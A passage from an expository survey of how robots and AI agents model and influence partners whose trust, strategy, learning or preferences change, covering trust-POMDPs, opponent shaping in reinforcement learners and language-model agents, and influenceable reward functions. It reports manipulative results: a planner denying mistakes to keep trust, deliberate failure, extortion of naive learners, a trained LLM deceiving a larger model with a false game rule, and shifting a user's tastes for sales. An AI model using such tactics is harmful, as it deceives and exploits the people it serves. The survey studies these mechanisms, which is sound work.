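Trust, θ, runs from 1 to 7. It determines the person's confidence b that the robot will succeed with a given object, and b determines how likely the person is to let the robot continue:

- b = S(γθ + η)
- Pr(person lets the robot continue) = S(b · reward for success + (1 − b) · reward for failure)

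Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and each object has its own γ and η. With the glass, a person who is 60% confident lets the robot continue 14% of the time, and one who is 90% confident, 86% of the time. Oddly, because so little is at stake with the bottles, the formula implies that even a person who is certain of success would step in 27% of the time.

After each event e, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person took the glass", the model draws the new level of trust from a normal distribution with mean α_e·θ + β_e. This is a shift rule with trust in place of the frame. However, trust is closer to a belief than to a preference, and an I-POMDP can already model people revising their opinion of a robot when they see it succeed. The trust-POMDP differs because it uses fitted coefficients instead of Bayes' rule to determine how far each event moves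 a person's trust, whether or not a rational observer would change their mind as much.

Chen and colleagues fitted the rule to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after every object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger falls when it had been high. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted better than one that ignored it, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40. This is modest evidence, since the trust model has at least three more parameters, and adding three irrelevant parameters would typically raise the log-likelihood by about 1.5.

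### Bottles first

The experiments compared two robots, one that planned using this model and a "myopic" one that ignored trust. The myopic robot went for the most valuable object first, so it began with the glass. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded if the person let them act.

Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more, both among 201 online participants (p = 0.006) and among 20 who worked with a real arm (p = 0.004). Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

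Building trust took almost no extra work here because the robot had to move the bottles anyway. The comparison also does not show how much tracking trust contributed. The experiments did not include a robot that always moved the bottles first without estimating anything, and such a robot might have done as well.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that successes raise trust more when they come early, so a myopic robot that was allowed to move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust by doing so. The better teams therefore seem to have had more trust when the robot reached for the glass, rather than more trust overall.

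### When more trust is worse

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time, allowed it to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. An attempt on the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the team does best if the person steps in.

The best plan starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before it reaches for the glass, and by then the person is likely to step in. Failing with all three bottles reduces the reward by at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 points.

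A robot that maximised trust instead would start with the glass, because people are most likely to step in at the beginning and a failure does less damage before trust has built up. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan earned −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the plan that maximised the team's reward. The gap is small, and Chen and colleagues did not test either plan on people.

A later experiment gives a clearer case of trust that lowers the score, although its designers were studying something else. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether a hospital robot should deliver medicine alone or under their remote control. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a remote-controlled one earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it alone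 earned 12.5 points on average. Participants who trusted the robot enough to do so therefore averaged 17.5 points less per delivery than they would have by steering it, leaving aside the effort of steering.

The researchers treated trust as either high or low and estimated how it changed after each delivery, using 60 trials from each of 16 people. After a success, high trust always stayed high, and low trust became high with probability 0.21. After a failure, the result depended on what the robot told the person:

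| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of any mistake | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A planner that used these estimates to keep trust high would deny its mistakes to people who trusted it and give long explanations to everyone else. Under the fitted probabilities, this policy would keep trust high 76% of the time for simple deliveries, compared with 59% if the robot always gave the long explanation. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. Sixteen people are too few to estimate the differences between messages precisely.

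Trust and performance do not always conflict. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a successor to the trust-POMDP, the person and the robot each form beliefs about the other's intentions and abilities. Making those beliefs more accurate raised both trust and team performance.

### Responding to trust without steering it

An assistant can also compensate for the effects of a person's trust without trying to change it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to make diagnoses, with advice from a simulated AI system. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the system's correct diagnoses, compared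 with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its advice when trust was 4 or below, and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. With 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition, the supporting reasons reduced wrongly rejected advice by 13–31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced wrongly accepted advice by 10–23% when trust was high. Giving supporting reasons every time was less useful and made the doctors less accurate.

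This assistant doesn't need a shift rule, but it must know how much the person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from the interactions alone, and none could reliably identify when trust was very high or very low. This is a problem for the trust-POMDP, which has to infer trust from behaviour.

People also differ in how their trust changes, so a model fitted to everyone at once may be wrong for a particular user. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used one equation for good performance and another for bad, so that the model can represent trust that is lost quickly and gained slowly. They fitted these equations to 51 people individually, in clusters of similar people, and as a single population. They suggest that the cluster models could let a system track a user's trust while rarely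 asking about it.

### Strategies without names

Trust is a suitable hidden state to model when the main question is whether the robot can do the job. Opponents and other drivers can change in ways that no questionnaire covers. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) therefore let the robot learn its own description of the partner. It represents the partner's strategy as a vector z of eight numbers. The strategy stays the same during an episode, such as one shot in air hockey, and may change before the next.

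The method trains three neural networks together:

1. An encoder takes the robot's record of the last episode (its states, actions and rewards) and outputs z for the next one.
2. A decoder uses z to predict what the robot will experience in the next episode, step by step.
3. A policy chooses the robot's actions from its present state and z.

Nobody has to label the partner's strategies. If an opponent is about to aim left, this will affect the robot's rewards, so the decoder can predict them well only if z carries information about the opponent's aim. The encoder learns to extract that information from the previous episode. Writing τ for the record of an episode and E for the encoder, the shift rule is

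z_(i+1) = E(τ_i)

The partner's next strategy should also depend on its present one, but Xie and colleagues leave that out because the record usually reveals it.

The robot needs no special reward to learn to influence its partner, because its policy maximises the total reward over all episodes, with later ones discounted. An action in episode i affects the reward for that episode and, by changing τ_i, the strategy the robot will face in the next. A robot trained on one episode at a time ignores the second effect, but one trained over many episodes will accept a lower reward now if the change in its partner's strategy lets it earn more in total.

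In one simulation, the robot chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved clockwise if the robot had ended the last episode inside the circle, and anticlockwise if it had ended outside. A version trained on single episodes learned to reach the target wherever it went. The full version stopped short or overshot to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. The two versions received the same reward when all the partner's strategies suited the robot equally well, as in simulated driving.

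### Air hockey

Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, and changed its aim after every shot based on where the blocker had last been. The blocker received a reward of 1 for each block and an extra 1 for blocking on the left. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. A standard learning algorithm with no model of the striker learned to guard one side and blocked 44%. The latent-strategy method blocked 91% of the last 100 shots.

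The single-episode version faced shots spread evenly over the three directions, while the full version drew 41% of shots to the left. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed the same way twice in a row. The full version's average reward was 1.15, compared with 1.0 for the single-episode version.

The striker's published rules show how this steering can work. If the puck arrives slightly to the left of the blocker, the striker follows a middle shot with a left one and a left shot with a middle one. A blocker that always stands slightly to the right of the puck therefore keeps the striker alternating between left and middle shots, but it has to block with the edge of its paddle. The full version did learn to block with the edges, and it failed more often against people, whose shots were less exact.

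For the test against a person, Xie and colleagues therefore used the single-episode version. With it, the robot blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert, compared with 18 of 40 with the standard algorithm. This is evidence that the robot could anticipate a person's changing aim, but the experiment didn't test whether the robot could steer that aim.

The method also works less well when the partner follows a more complicated rule. In the target-chasing simulation, a robot using the method earned −0.72 when the target reacted only to the last episode, close to the −0.56 earned by a robot that could see the target. When the target reacted to the last 11 episodes, the robot using the method earned −4.49, little better than the standard algorithm's −5.16, even though the method's encoder received all 11 records.

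### When the rule itself changes

The encoder learns one rule for how the partner changes, but a person may stop following that rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) trained a robot with partners who followed different rules, so that it could learn to influence a new partner quickly. In the user study, the robot spaced out coloured blocks so that people would take the nearest first and build the tower it preferred. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) developed the method further for partners whose rules shift over repeated interactions.

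Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how quickly a fixed rule for influencing people becomes less effective. Their simulated autonomous car tried to slow human drivers down, assuming that they would always act to maximize their own score. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants became more likely to pass the car instead of yielding. Ten people who drove with a steering wheel also got further along the road by the end.

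Their remedy is to put the rule into the hidden state as well. A second variable, φ, describes how the person chooses the next strategy, and it changes too:

- z′ = g_s(s, a, z, φ)
- φ′ = g_l(s, a, φ)

Here s is the physical state and a is the joint action. The method of Xie and colleagues is the special case in which φ never changes and the robot plans as if it will soon learn the hidden state. In simulations, a robot that planned this way had to relearn its partner's behaviour whenever φ changed. A robot that planned with both equations influenced its partners more often.

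In a driving study with 20 people, the full method slowed drivers more than two simpler controllers did across 30 encounters in each of two settings, and participants found it harder to predict. In a study with a drone and 11 people, Sagheb and colleagues built in this unpredictability by rewarding the drone for keeping people unsure when it would give way.

### Influence at the expense of trust

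An unpredictable robot may keep its influence over people but lose their trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) tried to balance influence and trust for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. In their model, φ is the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (it will assert itself) to 1 (it will give way). The strategy z weighs progress against safety. Drivers who expect the car to give way drive more aggressively.

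The planner has two costs to choose between:

- influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²
- trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H measures the driver's uncertainty and runs from 0 at either extreme of φ to 1 at φ = 0.5. The influence cost is 1 if the driver is sure the car will give way, 0.8 if the driver is sure it will not, and 0.05 if the driver is completely uncertain. In influence mode, the car therefore tries to keep the driver uncertain. An adaptive controller uses this mode when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ is above 0.7, and otherwise uses trust mode.

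Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three controllers and rated them on seven-point scales:

| Median rating | Trust mode only | Adaptive | Influence mode only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In trust mode, drivers increasingly took advantage of the car and held their lane. The adaptive controller limited this behavior significantly more than trust mode did, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of influence mode (p = 0.811). Mun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive controller preserved trust. Drivers trusted it more than influence mode (p = 0.0128), but their median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale.

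It is less clear whether the car has to be unpredictable. In simulation, a car that openly asserted itself did no better than one in trust mode. But the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, even when certain that the car would cut in. Real drivers might well slow down for an openly assertive car, but the researchers didn't test one with human participants.

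The shift rules also need better evidence. The designers set them by hand, and nobody can observe a real driver's beliefs to check them. Mun and colleagues instead compared the car's estimates with labels they calculated from the recorded drives using many of the same rules. Close agreement therefore shows the estimates are consistent with the model, but the model could still be wrong about drivers.

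### Comparing the shift rules

The designs fail in different ways because only some of them can revise the rule during use. For example, the trust-POMDP keeps updating its estimate of a person's trust, but its coefficients stay fixed at the values fitted to data from the original 222 people.

| Design | Internal state | Who supplies the shift rule | How fast the state moves | If the rule is wrong |
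| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irritation model | Irritation weight, from 0 to 1 | Researchers write it and fit each person's step size | Up to its full range in one round | The trustee may provoke the investor or miss a chance to repair the damage |
| Trust-POMDP | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Researchers choose a linear form and fit it to 222 people | A little after each object | The robot may reach for the glass too early or fail on purpose for nothing |
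| Two-state trust model | High or low trust | Researchers fit it to 16 people | Can flip after each delivery | A planner may choose a message that loses trust |
| Latent strategies | Eight unnamed numbers | A neural network learns it from repeated play | Can change completely between episodes | The robot misjudges the partner's next move until it has learned the new rule |
| Unified framework | A strategy and the rule by which it changes | Designers supply the possible rules and the robot infers which applies | The strategy quickly, the rule over many encounters | The robot can follow a switch between rules in its model but may mispredict any other |
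| BAIT | Driving strategy and belief about the car | Designers write it | In one-second steps, the strategy closes half the gap to its target and the belief a quarter | The car may misread the driver and choose the wrong mode |

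## Partners that learn: steering another agent's policy

A partner that learns by trial and error keeps changing its policy. Its internal state consists of its policy parameters θ_j, the numbers that determine how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The shift rule is its learning algorithm. The simplest such partner, a naive learner, repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that most improves its own expected payoff V_j:

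θ_j′ = θ_j + η · ∇_j V_j(θ_i, θ_j)

Here η is the step size and ∇_j is the gradient (the slope with respect to each of j's parameters). V_j also depends on agent i's parameters, θ_i, so i's policy partly determines what j learns. Choosing a policy with this effect in mind is called opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner.

### Two learners who treat each other as fixed

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

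Suppose the game repeats indefinitely. Agent i cooperates with probability p if j has just cooperated and q if j has just defected, while j cooperates with probability c whatever happens. Their average payoffs per round are

- V_i = −2 + 2c − [q + c(p − q)]
- V_j = −2 + 2[q + c(p − q)] − c

The slope of V_i is −c with respect to p and −(1 − c) with respect to q. Neither slope is ever positive, so a naive agent i learns to defect. The slope of V_j with respect to c is 2(p − q) − 1, so j also learns to defect unless p exceeds q by more than 0.5. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.2, both agents always defect after four updates, and each agent's payoff has fallen from −1.5 to −2. Each update improved the agent's payoff against its partner's policy at the time, but neither agent accounted for how its own change would affect what the other learned.

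The same thing happens when both agents can respond to the previous round. In 50 training runs reported in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98.

### Differentiating through the partner's next step

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, maximises i's payoff after j's next update, V_i(θ_i, θ_j + Δθ_j), instead of i's payoff against j's present policy. With a first-order approximation, the update becomes

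θ_i′ = θ_i + δ · ∇_i V_i + δη · (∇_j V_i)ᵀ ∇_i∇_j V_j

where δ is i's step size. The first term after θ_i is the naive update. The shaping term multiplies two quantities: ∇_j V_i measures how much i would gain from a change in j's parameters, and ∇_i∇_j V_j measures how a change in i's parameters would alter the direction in which j learns.

In the example, i gains 2 − (p − q) per unit increase in c. Raising p makes j's slope more positive at a rate of 2, and raising q makes it more negative at the same rate. The shaping term therefore adds 0.4 × (2 − p + q) to the slope for p and subtracts the same amount from the slope for q. If j remains naive, the probabilities change as follows:

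| Updates | p | q | c | i's payoff | j's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.23 | −1.69 | −1.94 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.57 | −1.31 | −1.68 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.68 | −1.81 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.45 | −2.11 |

Agent i first moves towards tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection. After two updates p − q is above 0.5, so j starts learning to cooperate. But once j cooperates more than about half the time, the naive term outweighs the shaping term, and i reciprocates j's cooperation less and less. By the twelfth update p has dropped below 0.5 and j is about to start learning to defect again. LOLA did not account for this because it models only j's next update.

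Foerster and colleagues' agents had richer policies, with a separate probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat, compared with 21% for naive learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. The LOLA agent gained more, but both did better than two naive learners playing each other.

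LOLA requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the partner's moves in the Coin Game, a grid world where players collect coins and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when given each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately.

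### The learning run as a larger game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the planning horizon to the partner's whole learning run. Its method, M-FOS, plays a larger game in which each step is a complete episode of the original game. The state contains both players' policy parameters. At each step, the shaper chooses its policy for the next episode and receives what it earns in that episode as its reward, and the partner then updates its parameters. One play of the larger game lasts 100 steps, and M-FOS learns over many plays how to maximise its total reward.

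This is planning with the partner's internal state in the state space, as in the earlier example of the irritable partner. M-FOS learns by trial and error how partners respond, so it doesn't need to know the shift rule or the partner's payoffs. In the small matrix games it sees the partner's current policy, while in the Coin Game it sees only past play. The drawback is that it must practise on many learning runs before it meets the partner that matters.

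Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its partner −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to sustain it. The partner would have earned more by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. Lu and colleagues explain that a single gradient update does not take the partner all the way to its best response, and M-FOS exploits the delay.

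M-FOS exploited even a partner without this delay, averaging −0.71 against one that could see its next policy and respond almost optimally. It had learned a form of extortion, in which cooperating remains the partner's best response but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents gained nothing by anticipating each other's LOLA updates, and took this as a sign that LOLA was hard to exploit. But M-FOS did exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing; with the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both scored about −1.

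### When two shapers meet

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. They still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1, but if they crash, both get −100. In Lu and colleagues' tests, each LOLA agent went straight to make the other swerve, and their average payoff was −85.96.

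Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in Chicken and −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma. They achieved these scores by training first against naive learners, then gradually switching to training against each other. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained only against them, but learns to reciprocate when trained against itself.

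Committing early can also help an agent win. LOLA beat M-FOS in Chicken, 0.87 to −0.94, because after its first update LOLA committed to going straight, while M-FOS started from a random policy. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS also learn its opening policy, M-FOS won 0.5 to −1.5.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) offers an explanation of why self-interested shapers cooperate. Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner. When two extortioners meet, each makes cooperation more rewarding for the other, so both learn to cooperate more. A population with both naive learners and shapers is therefore important, because agents learn extortion from playing against naive learners and then move toward cooperation when they play against other shapers.

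### Language models that learn from each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi extended model-free shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The partner updated its weights after every 20-round episode, while the shaper did so only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the partner's updates. The shaper's prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes, but nothing about the partner's weights.

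| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the first three games, the shaper exploited its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected, though it could have earned 1 by defecting. A likely reason is that a learner that has almost stopped defecting seldom discovers that defecting would earn more. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Naive pairs usually ended up hunting hare, but the shaper led its partner to hunt stag.

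The shaper pursued its own reward in both cases, so the payoffs determined whether the partner benefited. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper did best when both agents cooperated. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three of their games, even though some had started out fairly cooperative. They then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces the action that agent i takes at time t in proportion to

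A_i,t + βγ · A_j,t · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A_i,k

The advantage A measures how much better than expected things turned out for a player after a move, and β sets the strength of shaping. The second term reinforces actions that also benefit j when i has been doing well and discourages them when i has been doing badly, so the learning rule comes close to building in reciprocity.

The main test was Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages about how much each values some coins and then propose a division. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in three ways:

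| Pairing | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy agents, but somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate. The frozen agent steered the new agent's learning without learning anything itself. Training did not always succeed. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts with a model from another family failed. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages,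 though the finished agent does not.

### Partners that change through their context

A language model can adapt without any change to its weights because earlier moves and messages remain in its context and affect what it does next. Singh's *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma responded within a few rounds when the other player changed strategy.

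This kind of adaptation also makes a model exploitable. Piche and colleagues trained their Qwen model against a much larger one, a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the hands in rock-paper-scissors determine who values the coins more. The trained agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. The larger model accepted the claim, and its reward fell as the trained agent's rose.

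In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) examined whether adaptation through context can also lead to cooperation. They trained small sequence models, not full language models, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game. They learned to cooperate with each other.

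The researchers then tested the explanation step by step. An agent trained only against the simple strategies learned to identify its opponent and adapt to it within a game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Two of these extortioners became more cooperative when trained against each other. The agents learned to defect if the researchers told them at the start which opponent they faced, or removed the simple strategies from training.

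Variety among opponents therefore seems to matter, and the kind of variety may too. In one comparison by Piche and colleagues, language models trained against older versions of themselves, without the Advantage Alignment term, still became greedy. Older versions of one model may be too similar to teach an agent to adapt. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to large language models but have not tested this.

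Evidence from larger groups is weaker. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports less cooperation over five rounds when a group of models includes agents disposed to defect. But its cooperation measure includes the defectors' own moves, so it would fall even if they influenced no other agent.

### Shaping from ordinary experience

The most recent method, DUOS, needs very little information about the partner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used many simulated learning runs to train a network that updates an agent's policy after each match. During use, the network receives only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in its matches.

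In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is good evidence that the naive learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over the matches.

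Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, when the copies trained against each other, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their two payoffs, which makes cooperation the best choice for both in the prisoner's dilemma. DUOS therefore shows that an agent can exploit naive learners and still cooperate with a copy of itself, but not that self-interest alone leads it to cooperate.

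DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of five games, although other shapers often beat it. In Chicken, neither DUOS nor two earlier shapers would swerve, so they mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned an ordinary update rule and did no shaping.

| Method | What it needs to know about the partner | Against a naive learner | Against its own kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA | Parameters or an estimate of them, payoffs and learning rule | Both gain, LOLA more | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, crashes in Chicken |
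| M-FOS | Current policy in matrix games, past play in the Coin Game | Exploits it | Cooperates after training against itself |
| Language-model shaper | Past moves | Exploits it, or cooperates if that pays more | No result |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantages during training, then only moves and messages | Teaches it to cooperate | Mostly cooperates |
| DUOS | Past moves | Exploits it | Cooperates after training on shared payoffs |

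These results include both cooperation and exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, which one occurs depends largely on whether the partner can retaliate. A naive learner adjusts to whatever the shaper does, so the shaper can keep most of the gains. A partner that is also a shaper can retaliate and reduce the payoff from exploitation.

### Learners that cannot be steered

A learner can also protect itself through its choice of learning rule. In research on online learning, "non-manipulability" is a property of the learner rather than an assumption about the world. A learner is non-manipulable if an opponent can do no better in the long run by changing its strategy over time than by playing one fixed strategy.

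Many standard algorithms lack this property, even though they guarantee "no regret", which means that over time the learner does about as well per round as the best single action would have done against the same opponent moves. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) identifies the popular Multiplicative Weights algorithm as manipulable by a strategic opponent. A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, means that the learner also could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent facing such a learner earns no more per round in the long run than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to one strategy and letting the learner respond.

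This protection against exploitation also prevents a partner from teaching the learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. With the other player's moves held fixed, changing any cooperative move to a defection gains the learner 1. A learner with no regret over its individual moves must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely, and its partner can't earn more than −2 in the long run.

Protecting a group of learners from manipulation is harder than protecting one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that several learners can each have no swap regret and still be manipulable as a group. The paper constructs algorithms that protect the whole group, but these must compute an equilibrium among the learners in every round. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can combine no regret with joint protection in all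 games, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### A fixed rule with moving parameters

Whether a learning partner violates the I-POMDP's non-manipulability assumption depends on how the modeller describes the partner. If the partner's frame includes its current policy, every update changes the frame. But the learning rule stays the same, so a subintentional model can represent the learner as one fixed function of its observations, just as it can represent an irritable partner.

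The same mathematics of shaping applies whether agent i changes its partner's parameters or its partner's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) considers any partner whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule. Agent i's parameters then affect its own payoff both directly and through the partner's state. If that state is the partner's parameters and the partner learns naively, the result is LOLA. If it is the partner's belief, the same formula describes how to inform or mislead a Bayesian observer, which the 2005 non-manipulability assumption allows.

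In one version of LOLA, agent i influences its partner j through more than what j observes. When j is a naive learner that uses the exact gradient of V_j, it responds to i's probabilities of acting in situations that may never have arisen, so no record of i's moves could have revealed them. If j instead estimates the gradient from play, it responds only to what has happened, and a fixed function of its observations can describe its behavior.

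An agent's ability to plan around a learning partner depends on whether it represents how θ_j changes. An I-POMDP agent can plan to shape a learner if its candidate models include the learning rule. If they include only fixed policies, it can keep revising its estimate of the partner's policy but cannot represent how its own actions change that policy. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner that ignored these changes scored −1.98 against another naive learner, while M-FOS, which planned for them, scored −0.51 against the same kind of partner.

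## What to maximise when preferences can be influenced

In an I-POMDP, agent i may care what agent j believes or wants. Under Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's non-manipulability assumption, i can earn a bonus for j holding certain beliefs only through what j observes. A bonus for j having certain wants doesn't affect i's plans, because i can't change what j wants.

Once a shift rule lets agent i's actions change agent j's frame, rewarding i for satisfying j's preferences gives i an incentive to change those preferences. Even without this reward, i may gain from changing j's preferences if they affect i's own reward.

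### One partner, three objectives

Suppose agent i runs a shop for hobby equipment and recommends one activity a week to agent j for ten weeks. Agent j always follows the recommendation, but would paint if left alone. It starts as a painter, who values a week of painting at 2 and a week of climbing at 0. A week of climbing turns j into a climber, who values a week of climbing at 3 and a week of painting at 0. A week of painting turns j back into a painter. Agent j buys new equipment from i whenever its tastes change.

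| Plan | Sales for i | Value by j's initial tastes | Value by j's tastes each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always paint | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always climb | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Alternate, starting with climbing | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each column has a different best plan. To maximise sales, i keeps changing j's tastes, and j spends every week on the activity it currently dislikes. To satisfy j's initial preferences, i recommends painting throughout. To satisfy j's preferences as they change, i turns j into a climber in the first week. This loses 2 in that week and gains 1 in each of the other nine.

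The 2005 model holds j's frame constant, so the last two columns always agree and there is no need to choose between them. When the frame can change, the numbers alone don't determine which column to use. They would be the same if the second hobby were playing slot machines, but few people would then call the 27 an improvement.

### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

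- a set of states S;
- a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states θ;
- a set of actions A for the AI system;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which covers changes in both the world and the person;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is closer to a type than to a frame. The transition function contains a shift rule, but the model is otherwise simpler than an I-POMDP. Only the AI acts, and it knows θ and how θ changes, so it doesn't need to infer them. The remaining question is what it should maximise.

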